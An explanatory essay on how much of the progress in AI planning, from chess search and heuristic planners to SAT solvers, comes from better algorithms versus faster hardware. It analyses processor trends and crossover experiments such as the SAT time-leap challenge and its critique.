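# How Much of the Progress in AI Planning Comes from Algorithms and How Much from Hardware

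## What planning systems do and where their speed comes from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a present state to a goal, by working out the consequences before acting. Planning programs route vans, schedule factories and play chess. They have become far more capable since the first ones appeared in the 1960s, and over the same decades computers became faster by many orders of magnitude. How much of the improvement came from faster hardware and how much from better algorithms matters for forecasting, because the two improve at different rates, and the kind of hardware progress that sped up older planners has slowed a great deal since about 2005.

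### A small delivery problem

In a small example problem, a van and two parcels start at a depot. One parcel must go to a clinic and the other to a school, and roads join all three places directly. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, here the positions of the van and each parcel. The van can be in three places and each parcel in four (the same three, or inside the van), so the problem has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. The *actions* are driving to another place, loading a parcel that is where the van is, and unloading a parcel. The *goal* is any state in which both parcels are at their destinations. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into a goal state. The shortest plans have six actions, and one of them is to load both parcels, drive to the clinic, unload its parcel, drive to the school, and unload the other.

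*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition of this "classical" form of planning. A problem consists of a finite set of states, one known initial state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the single state that results from taking an action in a given state, and a non-negative cost for each action. Nothing happens by chance, and the planner knows everything relevant. Most classical planners read problems written in a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and must handle problems their programmers never saw.

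A planner can find the plan by growing a *search tree*. The root is the initial state, and it has four branches: load the first parcel, load the second, drive to the clinic, drive to the school. Each branch leads to a state with branches of its own. The *branching factor*, the average number of choices at each step, is 3 across the 48 states. From the depot the van can carry out 1,492 sequences of six actions, four of which deliver both parcels, and the number of sequences keeps multiplying with each further step. The whole tree down to that depth has 2,125 nodes, nearly all of them repeats, because there are only 48 states. A program that records the states it has visited and skips repeats examines at most 48, so it finds an equally short plan on the same machine with less than a fortieth of the work.

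A *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, saves more. For the van, the distance can be estimated by counting the remaining loadings and unloadings: two for a parcel waiting away from its destination, one for a parcel in the van, and none for a delivered parcel. At the start this gives 4, while the true distance is 6. The search algorithm A\* (pronounced "A star") adds this estimate to the number of actions already taken and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. Loading a parcel first scores 1 + 3 = 4. Driving off empty scores 1 + 4 = 5, so A\* puts that option aside. When the heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining, as here, the first plan A\* returns is a shortest plan.

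Katz and colleagues point out that A\* spends most of its computation on that guarantee, proving that no better plan exists, which makes it a poor choice for someone who would accept any plan that works. A new planner can therefore look much faster than an old one simply because it solves an easier problem, so a fair comparison has to give both planners the same task.

The running time of such a search is the number of states examined multiplied by the time spent on each. A faster computer reduces only the time per state, while a better program can reduce either factor, though reducing one often increases the other. For example, a more accurate heuristic leaves fewer states to examine but takes longer to compute.

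The following chapters cover four families of planning system. *Classical planners* search through states much as in the van example, usually with a heuristic derived from the problem description. *Satisfiability and optimisation solvers* are general mathematical programs that work on a translation of the planning task, such as a logical formula that can be true only if a plan of a given length exists. *Game programs* search through their own moves and the opponent's replies, and score the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote or a neural network learned. *Language models* write a plan as text with no built-in guarantee that it is valid, so a person or a program has to check it.

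### Why processors stopped speeding up as they used to

Moore's Law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not by itself imply anything about how fast they switch. The link to speed came from *Dennard scaling*, which the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974. As transistors shrink, a chip of the same size can hold more of them and run them faster without drawing more power.

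The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch it), *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. If every length shrinks by 30%, each transistor takes up about half its former area and its capacitance falls by 30%. If the voltage also falls by 30%, the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast, and the power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area and give off about the same heat as before. For some thirty years, this scaling made almost any program faster without a change to its code.

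Dennard's rule broke down because voltage did not fall fast enough. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), it fell by about 15% per generation, where the rule called for 30%. With 0.85 in the same formula, the heat per square millimetre rises by 47% with each generation, or more than threefold in three generations. Engineers could not simply lower the voltage further. Dennard's rule had left out leakage current (which passes through a transistor even when it is off) and the threshold voltage needed to switch the transistor on. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) traces the breakdown to these two factors, which together set a minimum power for each transistor. Accounts date the breakdown to between 2004 and 2007, after which manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds because they could no longer remove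 the heat.

Transistor counts kept rising. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) objects that the popular press had come to use "Moore's Law" for the combined effect of transistor counts, Dennard scaling and better chip design. The distinction matters here because a given program stopped running much faster on new computers years before it was widely accepted that Moore's Law itself had slowed.

Speed gains for programs that do one thing at a time slowed sharply after 2004. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) collected 5,052 results from SPEC, the industry's standard speed tests, and found a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004 but only a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years. Its trend line was drawn by eye. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) fitted a regression to later versions of the same tests, with breaks at 2005 and 2015. They separated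 the time to finish a single task from throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time. Their estimates below are converted to annual rates and cover integer programs, the kind without fractional arithmetic, which is closest to most search.

| Hardware introduced | Single task: growth per year | Doubling time | Throughput: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
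| Before 2005 | 33% | 2.4 years | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 2005 to 2015 | 17% | 4.3 years | 42% | 2.0 years |
| After 2015 | 9% | 7.9 years | 20% | 3.9 years |

The SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers, so the exact rates may not apply to desktop machines, but the pattern is clear. Throughput growth stayed strong for a decade after single-task speed growth had slowed, because chips kept gaining cores.

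Even the remaining 9% has little to do with clock speed. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a model to 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 onwards. Across the range of machines tested, clock frequency accounts for a performance difference of about 22%, and memory bandwidth (how quickly data reaches the processor) for a factor of two. Newer memory tends to arrive together with newer processors and larger caches, so some of the effect attributed to bandwidth may come from them. If the result is roughly right, it matters for planners that keep millions of visited states in memory and constantly look them up.

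### Cores, graphics processors and money

Before the break, designers spent most of their extra transistors on making a single core faster, for instance by having it execute instructions out of order. Afterwards, as *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) recounts, they put several cores on each chip. These can run several programs at once, or one program divided into parallel parts. The hard part is dividing the program. By Amdahl's Law, if a fraction *s* of the work has to run in sequence, *n* cores speed up the whole by a factor of at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, 64 cores make the program less than nine times as fast.

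Chip designers also use the transistors for vector instructions, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers in a single step. Graphics processors extend this idea to thousands of simple arithmetic units, and specialised chips such as Google's tensor processing units are built around the matrix multiplication that neural networks require. This hardware suits long, regular arithmetic much better than a search that jumps from state to state and branches unpredictably. A language model or a neural game program can therefore use nearly everything that chip designers have added since 2005, while a classical planner on one core gets roughly the gain shown in the table's single-task column.

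Prices have followed a similar pattern. Grace (2017), who called the available records "a real mess", found that a tenfold fall in the price of computing used to take about four years and now seemed to take about twelve. Graphics processors have improved faster than that recent rate. An earlier study by the research group Epoch AI, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The group's current estimate for AI chips, in *Chip performance per dollar*, is growth of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Within that period, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and a real program may get much less performance from the chip.

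Total computing power grows faster than that, because buyers also spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at a factor of 2.5 a year. In the group's quarterly sales figures, spending on the chips it covers rose 63% after inflation, from about $120 billion in 2024 to about $196 billion in 2025, and performance per dollar rose 91%. Together these increases gave buyers about 3.1 times as much computing power, which is above the trend because of the spurt in 2025. Better chips accounted for a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending accounts for a larger share of the growth in compute used to train leading language models. That compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year and its cost by a factor of 3.5, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing.

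### Three gains and a table with four cells

A planner can thus improve in three ways. A *hardware gain* comes from running the same program on a faster machine. A *spending gain* comes from buying more machines or more time at unchanged prices and speeds. An *algorithmic gain* comes from running a better program on the same machine for the same time, such as the version of the van program that skips repeated states.

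The obvious way to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms on speed is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. The following example of this test uses made-up running times.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| **New program** | 50 seconds | 2 seconds |

From the top left to the bottom right, the time falls by a factor of 500. The new machine alone gives a speedup of 10 times, and the new program alone gives 20 times. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 200. The remaining factor of 2.5 is the *interaction*, the improvement that appears only when better hardware and better algorithms are combined.

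Because hardware and algorithms interact, hardware's share of the improvement depends on which program is used to measure it. The same four measurements give two correct percentages on a logarithmic scale. With the old program, changing the machine gives a factor of 10, which is 37% of the total improvement. With the new program, the same change gives a factor of 25, or 52% of the total.

Gains from software and hardware probably interact in practice. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that after Moore's Law most further speed will have to come from software, algorithms and chip architecture. In their best-known example, careful programming made the multiplication of two large matrices more than 60,000 times as fast as a naive Python version. Spreading the work over many cores contributed a factor of about 7, and using vector instructions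 contributed a factor of about 9. Neither change would have sped up the program on a machine with one core and no vector unit.

Neil Thompson, one of the paper's co-authors, later led a study that credited computing power with 49% to 94% of the improvement in weather forecasting, oil exploration, protein folding and two other fields. In an MIT News Q&A about the study, Thompson stressed that weather forecasters repeatedly redesign their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more computing power, rather than just moving an old program to a faster computer. Some of the improvement that such a study credits to hardware therefore comes from programming work that only the hardware made worthwhile.

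Spending needs to be counted separately from hardware progress, because a newer machine may also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Epoch AI calculates that a buyer with a fixed budget gets about 37 times the performance, and the rest of the gain comes from spending more.

Few sources fill all four cells. The historical record usually fills only the top left and bottom right, with old programs on the machines of their day and new programs on today's. The much-quoted 43-million-fold speedup in production planning comes from that comparison. Planning competitions fill one column, because the organisers run every entry on the same hardware under the same time and memory limits. A *crossover experiment* fills the whole table, but it needs old code that still runs, an old machine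 that still works, and problems that take the new program long enough to measure but that the old one can still solve. If the old program never finishes, its cell holds only a lower bound on its running time, and any speedup calculated from it is also a lower bound.

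## How far a faster computer carries a search

Theory gives some idea of what to expect in the four cells, because the cost of looking ahead grows in a simple way. If a program has *b* choices at every step, there are *b*ᵈ sequences of *d* steps. A blind search that can examine *N* states therefore reaches a depth of about

*d* = log *N* / log *b*.

Korf (1985) expressed the difficulty of a search problem in terms of its branching factor, *b*, and the depth of its solution. A machine *k* times as fast examines *k* times as many states in the same time, which lets it search log *k* / log *b* steps deeper, regardless of how deep the search already went.

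A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a step here is one move by one player. Searching a billion positions therefore reaches a depth of 5.8, meaning five full steps and more than half of the sixth. A machine 1,000 times as fast adds 1.9 steps, and doubling the speed adds 0.2. Searching one step deeper requires a 35-fold speedup. Single-task speed grew 33% a year before 2005, so a speedup of that size took about 12 years. Growth has been 9% a year since 2015, and at that rate it would take about 40 years.

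### Alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs got around this limit partly by skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose a program has established that its first move leads to an even position at worst. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other 34 replies, because they cannot make that move better than the first. This method, called *alpha-beta pruning*, returns the same result as the full search.

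The saving is largest when the program always tries the best move first. It then has to consider only one move at many of the positions where it would otherwise consider 35. With *b* moves at each position and an even number of steps *d*, the smallest possible number of final positions is 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) credits the general formula to Knuth and Moore. A four-step chess search needs 2,449 final positions instead of 1,500,625. The effective branching factor falls from 35 to its square root, about 5.9, so the program can search twice as deep with the same number of positions.

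| | One million positions | One billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain search** | 3.9 steps | 5.8 steps |
| **Alpha-beta, best case** | 7.8 steps | 11.7 steps |

The thousandfold faster machine lets plain search look 1.9 steps further ahead and search with alpha-beta pruning 3.9 steps further. Plain search must examine *N*² positions to get as deep as alpha-beta gets with *N*, so pruning is equivalent to an *N*-fold speedup, or a factor of a million on the slower machine and a billion on the faster one. This is a *scale-dependent gain*, meaning an algorithmic gain whose size changes with the amount of compute. Researchers have since found such gains in language models too.

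A program does not know the best move before it searches, so it cannot always examine that move first. Pearl's *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* analyzes the case where the final positions have random values, so the order of the moves carries no information. The effective branching factor is then *x* / (1 − *x*), where *x* is the positive solution of *x*ᵇ + *x* = 1 and *b* is the number of moves per position. With 35 moves, it is about 13, and searching a billion positions reaches a depth of 8.1. Pearl's rule of thumb is that pruning without good ordering increases search depth by a factor of about 4/3, compared with 2 in the best case.

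Real programs get close to the best case. They search one step deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. Plaat and colleagues found that in three strong programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, the first move tried was sufficient at over 90% of the pruned positions, except near the bottom of the tree. Published figures for four chess programs put their search trees at between 1.2 and 2.2 times the supposed minimum. Even a factor of 2.2 reduces the search depth by less than half a step, so by the mid-1990s there was little left to gain from better move ordering alone.

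The supposed minimum was too high, though. A program stops at the first reply it finds that refutes a move, even if another reply might have refuted it with a much smaller search. Different move orders also lead to the same position, and recognising these repeats made the minimal chess tree at nine steps smaller by a factor of 4. A later chapter uses measured rating gains to address how much an extra step improves play.

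### What a heuristic saves

In problems without an opponent, the main way to reduce the amount of searching is to use a heuristic. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968), which introduced A\*, uses the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. The heuristic is the straight-line distance to the destination, which can never exceed the distance by road.

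A\* with a straight-line estimate always returns the shortest route. Suppose it were about to return a route of 120 km when one of 100 km exists. Some city on the shorter route would still be unexamined. The distance to that city plus the straight-line estimate for the rest is at most 100 km, so A\*, which always continues from the lowest such sum, would have examined that city first. The guarantee requires A\* to examine every reachable state whose sum is below the length of the best plan. If the heuristic is zero everywhere, those are all the states closer to the start than the goal is.

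The *effective branching factor* of a search is the number of branches per state in a perfectly regular tree with the same depth and the same number of states. *Effective Branching Factor*, a lecture slide deck, gives measurements for two heuristics on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame. The weaker heuristic counts the tiles out of place, and the stronger one adds up each tile's distance from its place.

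| Moves in the solution | Blind search | A\*, weaker heuristic | A\*, stronger heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 states | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 12 | 364,404 | 227 | 73 |
| 14 | 3,473,941 | 539 | 113 |

At 12 moves the effective branching factors are 2.78, 1.42 and 1.24. The comparison somewhat overstates the heuristics' advantage. The puzzle has only 181,440 reachable arrangements, so most of the 3.5 million states in the last row are repeats. Compared with a blind search that skipped repeats, the stronger heuristic would reduce the number of states searched by a factor of at most about 1,600 at the depth in that row.

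It is tempting to read the table as showing that a heuristic, like alpha-beta pruning, permanently lowers the branching factor. An analysis by Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001) suggests otherwise. They studied IDA\*, a version of A\* that saves memory by searching one path at a time and starting over with a higher limit on the sum. Such a search up to depth *k* examines about

*N*₀*P*(*k*) + *N*₁*P*(*k* − 1) + … + *N*ₖ*P*(0)

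states, where *N*ᵢ is the number of states at depth *i* and *P*(*m*) is the share of states whose heuristic value is at most *m*. If *N*ᵢ grows as *b*ⁱ, the whole sum approaches *b*ᵏ times a constant that depends on the heuristic. The heuristic then cuts the work by the same factor at any large depth. With three choices per step, for example, a heuristic that cuts the work 1,000-fold is worth about 6.3 extra steps whether the search goes 20 steps deep or 50. For forecasting, that makes a fixed heuristic more like a one-off purchase of a faster machine than like alpha-beta pruning.

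The weaker heuristic in the slides is consistent with this, since its effective branching factor rises from 1.33 at eight moves to 1.44 at 14. In *Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search*, Breyer and Korf found experimentally that the analysis also applies to A\* with minor changes. The analysis has less clear implications for a finite problem when the search skips all repeated states, because the search eventually runs out of new ones.

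More memory can also improve a program's heuristic, so better hardware can directly improve the algorithm. In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) had the program solve parts of the puzzle beforehand, such as a subset of the cube's movable pieces, and store the exact number of moves in a table. Korf hypothesized that running time multiplied by memory equals the number of states in the problem, so doubling the memory would halve the time. If the relation holds, a machine with ten times the speed and ten times the memory can handle a problem with 100 times as many states in the same time. But the number of states usually grows exponentially with problem size, and Holte (2014) examined how the same relation therefore limits such tables on larger problems.

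### Problems that stay hard

No heuristic is likely to make planning easy in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, although Bylander noted that this was unproved.

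Planning is hard partly because a short problem description can require an enormously long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, and no computer can reduce that number. Even so, deciding whether a plan exists takes little memory. To check for a plan of at most *N* actions between two states, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way. It stores only about log *N* states at a time, but it repeats a huge amount of work.

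Planning often remains hard even when the actions are simple. It is still PSPACE-complete if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If actions can only make conditions true and never false, the shortest plan cannot have more actions than there are conditions, but planning is still NP-complete, which computer scientists also believe to be intractable. Planning can be solved in polynomial time when actions have no preconditions, or when each has a single effect and its preconditions only require things to be true. Bylander showed that planning is at least NP-hard with just one precondition and one effect per action, a case that Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues are still studying in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

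These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are much easier. For example, a van driver can deliver parcels one at a time if the route need not be short. Helmert and Röger (2008) give a more informative limit for planners in use. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, they asked how much A\* would have to search if its heuristic were always within a small constant of the true distance. Such heuristics probably can't be found for most planning problems, so the answer is an optimistic bound.

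In the test problem Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls there are 10,092,544 reachable states. A\* must still examine 5,046,269 of them if its heuristic is off by one action, and 10,092,510 if it is off by three, which is no better than blind search. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so a vast number of intermediate states lie on some shortest plan, and A\* has to go through them to prove that no shorter plan exists. An older theorem by Pohl showed that a heuristic with constant error keeps the work linear, but it assumed a single goal state and only one route to each state, which the common planning benchmarks violate.

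By the paper's formula, a machine with 1,000 times the speed and memory would raise the limit from 16 balls to 24 in the same time. A program that treats the balls as interchangeable has only 128 states to consider for 16 balls and 192 for 24. Helmert and Röger argue that beyond some point refining the heuristic is "basically fruitless", and recommend exploiting symmetries of this kind or simplifying the problem. Their bounds apply to heuristic search for optimal plans, not to satisfiability solvers or to planners that accept any valid plan. The optimal planners of the time solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while FF, which does not require optimal plans, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

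### Memory and parallel processors

The calculations so far assume that a faster machine examines proportionally more states, but A\* often runs out of memory before it can do so. A planner that examines a million new states a second and stores each in 100 bytes fills 64 gigabytes in under 11 minutes. A processor ten times as fast fills it in about one. IDA\* avoids this problem because its memory use grows only in proportion to depth, but, as *Enhanced Iterative-Deepening Search* points out, it re-examines the shallow parts of the tree in every round, which takes up part of the faster processor's time.

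Parallel processors may do unnecessary work when they start on a move early, because alpha-beta pruning uses the scores of earlier moves to decide what to skip. Suppose 35 processors share a four-step chess search by taking one first move each, without exchanging scores. Even with perfect move ordering, each has to examine 1,259 final positions. A single processor would need 2,449 for the entire search, so the 35 together finish only 1.9 times as fast. Practical programs share scores and divide the work lower down in the tree, which helps a good deal, but they cannot fully avoid the unnecessary work that comes from starting early.

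Amdahl's Law caps the speedup from parallel cores, and so further limits the depth of a search, which already grows only with the logarithm of speed. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 64 cores run the search not quite nine times as fast. With alpha-beta at its best, that adds 1.2 steps of depth, compared with 2.3 for a full 64-fold speedup, and no number of cores could add more than 1.3. The cap applies to a single decision, so a firm with thousands of separate planning problems can give each one its own core and lose very little.

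### How often algorithms have outpaced hardware

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Its data came only from linear programming. Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked whether that example was typical in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They assembled 113 *algorithm families* from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of the successive algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list.

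"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" compared algorithms by how the number of operations grows with input size, *n*, in the worst case. If an old method takes *n*² operations and a new one *n* log *n*, the improvement is the first number divided by the second, about 100 for *n* = 1,000 and about 50,000 for *n* = 1 million. The paper converted the total improvement in each family of algorithms to an annual rate and compared it with the growth of processor speed on the SPEC integer tests between 1978 and 2017. It excluded three families whose formulas were too different to compare, which left 110.

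| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Progress in the median family outpaces hardware only when the input size reaches about a trillion. Progress also varied widely between families. Nearly half hardly improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. So the council's claim holds for some problems, and for many when inputs are large, but linear programming was a poor guide to algorithms in general.

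For planning, the survey probably understates what algorithms have contributed. Sherry and Thompson considered only exact algorithms, and counted the step from one exponential method to another as no improvement because neither would finish in any practical time at *n* = 1 billion. But a chess search covers only a dozen or so steps, and halving the exponent there reduces the number of positions from 10¹⁸ to 10⁹. Even without this rule, alpha-beta pruning would get no credit, because in the worst case it still examines the whole tree. The same goes for heuristics that help on most problems without improving the worst one, and for planners that give up optimality to find a plan quickly.

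Operation counts can also overstate progress when a method with better growth has such large overheads that nobody can use it. The best-known case is a group of matrix multiplication algorithms from 1990 onwards that, as far as the two researchers know, no one has implemented. They reconstructed the overheads for 65% of the algorithm families and found almost no systematic increase, so this is probably a minor problem. A larger omission is everything that makes a program run well on a particular machine. The survey excludes parallel versions and savings in memory, and it would count the 60,000-fold speedup of matrix multiplication through careful programming as no improvement, because the number of multiplications stayed the same.

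## Old and new solvers run on old and new computers

Running old and new programs on real machines measures effects that operation counts miss. The most complete test used satisfiability solvers, which many planners rely on, and covered all four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new computers.

### Planning as satisfiability

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause, such as "*a* is true or *b* is false", holds when at least one of its conditions does.

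In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating planning problems into such formulas. The planner first fixes a number of steps, say six for the van and its two parcels. It then creates a variable for every possible fact at every moment, such as "the first parcel is in the van after step 2". The van has three possible positions and each parcel has four, so there are 11 facts at each of seven moments, or 77 variables. Each of the six steps could be any of 18 actions (6 drives, 6 loadings and 6 unloadings), which adds another 108 variables.

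The clauses express the rules of the problem. Some fix the starting positions and require both parcels to be at their destinations after step 6. Others require that an action's preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it, that no fact changes unless an action changes it, and that each step has at most one action. If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies every clause, the action variables set to true are the plan. If it proves that no such assignment exists, the planner adds a step and tries again. For the van, the formulas for up to five steps are unsatisfiable and the one for six steps is satisfiable, so no plan is shorter than the one the planner finds.

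The 185 variables have about 5 × 10⁵⁵ possible assignments, far too many to try one by one. The standard method of the early 1990s, DPLL (named for its inventors' initials), sets one variable at a time and works out what that implies for the others. For example, if the van is at the depot after step 1, it cannot also be at the clinic. When a clause becomes impossible to satisfy, the solver backtracks, which means it undoes its latest choice and tries the opposite value.

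Backtracking wastes a lot of time repeating mistakes. Suppose the solver has left the first parcel at the depot until after step 4. Delivering it takes three more actions and only two steps remain, so this cannot work, but a backtracking solver may repeat the failure for every combination of choices about the second parcel. A *clause-learning* solver traces the failure to its cause and adds a clause that rules it out, in this case "the first parcel is not at the depot after step 4". It also jumps back past any choices unrelated to the failure.

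The solver Grasp introduced clause learning in 1996, and Chaff made it much faster in 2001. Chaff watches two conditions in each clause and doesn't check the clause until one of them fails, which avoids most of the bookkeeping. Its rule for choosing the next variable also takes far less computation at each step than Grasp's.

### The time leap challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares two imaginary teams, one with new solvers on an old computer and the other with old solvers on a new computer. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one, bought in 2019, had Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems, most of them from past solver competitions. Both computers ran recent versions of Linux, and the researchers compiled the solvers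 with recent compilers where they had the source code.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Any of the three old solvers** | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Any of the three new solvers** | 124 | 198 |

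The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, while the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem solved by at least one solver in the group. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

That conclusion compares only two of the four cells. On the old machine, the best old solver solves 73 problems and the best new solver solves 106. On the new machine, the best old solver solves 93 and the best new solver solves 195. The new machine alone adds 20 problems and the new solvers alone add 33. Together they add 122, so the interaction accounts for 69, more than both separate gains combined.

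With so much interaction, hardware's share depends mainly on which change gets the credit first.

| Change credited first | Credit to hardware | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 problems (16%) | 102 problems (84%) |
| Algorithms | 89 problems (73%) | 33 problems (27%) |

Averaging the two rows gives 45% for hardware and 55% for algorithms. But this splits the interaction equally between them, and the experiment provides no reason to prefer an equal split to any other.

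Some of the interaction may come from counting solved problems instead of measuring speed. For example, a new computer and a new solver might each be 10 times as fast as the old one, making them 100 times as fast together. If 10 of the unsolved problems need up to 10 times the old computing budget and another 60 need between 10 and 100 times, either improvement alone solves 10 more problems and both together solve 70. The count shows an interaction of 50 problems because 70 is 50 more than the sum of the separate gains, even though the speedups only multiply.

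The ranking of the solvers also changes with the machine. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, comes first among the new solvers on the new machine but last on the old one, where it solves 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. MapleSat19 may also start slowly and need more computing time. If the new machine is about 20 times as fast, 900 seconds on the old one equal only about 45 seconds on the new one. Running the old machine for five hours per problem would help distinguish these explanations.

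The researchers also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented the old and new methods in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks. His backtracking solver handled 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. When a second program simplified the formulas first, the backtracking solver went from 4 to 45. The clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore changed the number of problems solved by −2, 41 or 67, depending on the program. The drop from 6 to 4 suggests that small differences in these tests can be noise or errors.

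The challenge also limited how much of the new machine the solvers could use. Each solver could use only 512 megabytes of the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory, and the challenge excluded parallel solvers, which would have used the extra cores. The hardware gain in the table therefore comes mainly from single-core speed. The challenge also left out the largest recent competition problems because they would not have run on the old machine.

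### Wrong answers

More seriously, Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were right. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, called the experiment "bogus" for this reason. In one case zChaff returned "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second, without making a single choice, and Grasp gave the same answer. The other solvers found the problem unsatisfiable, but Fichte and colleagues still credited both old solvers with solving it.

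Biere and colleagues counted nine such disagreements for the old solvers on the new machine, leaving aside problems that only zChaff claimed to solve. They also found seven for the new solvers' team on an old Sun computer that is not in the main table. They thought a corrected count would make the new solvers look much better. Fichte and colleagues promised to deal with the errors in an extended version.

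Grasp's results look especially doubtful. It solved only three more problems on a far faster machine, and on the old machine it solved 73 to zChaff's 48. In Biere and colleagues' tests, which used a repaired version, Grasp finished last or close to last on every set of problems and far behind Chaff. The two groups used different versions of Grasp, so this does not prove that many of the 73 answers were wrong. Still, the decomposition should not depend on those answers.

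| How the cells are filled | Hardware alone | Algorithms alone | Interaction | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver in each cell | 20 | 33 | 69 | 122 |
| Average of the three solvers | 27 | 41 | 70 | 138 |
| Any of the three solvers | 37 | 37 | 37 | 111 |
| Best solver, leaving out Grasp | 45 | 58 | 44 | 147 |

Without Grasp, the interaction falls from 57% of the total gain to 30%. Hardware's share is then 31% if hardware is credited first and 61% if algorithms are. The most precise conclusion the data support is that, in every row, the new solvers alone add at least as much as the new machine alone and the interaction is substantial.

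### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

For their museum, Biere and colleagues collected solvers from 1992 onwards, adapted them to modern compilers and fixed the bugs that produced wrong answers. Some old solvers, for instance, silently cut off clauses above a certain length. All the solvers ran on the same type of machine, with a processor from 2016, for up to 5,000 seconds per problem. In the final runs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on any of the paper's six problem sets.

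The following results, from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, use problems from three competitions.

| Solver | 2002 problems (of 100) | 2011 problems (of 300) | 2022 problems (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 64 | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 71 | 213 | 201 |
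| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 |

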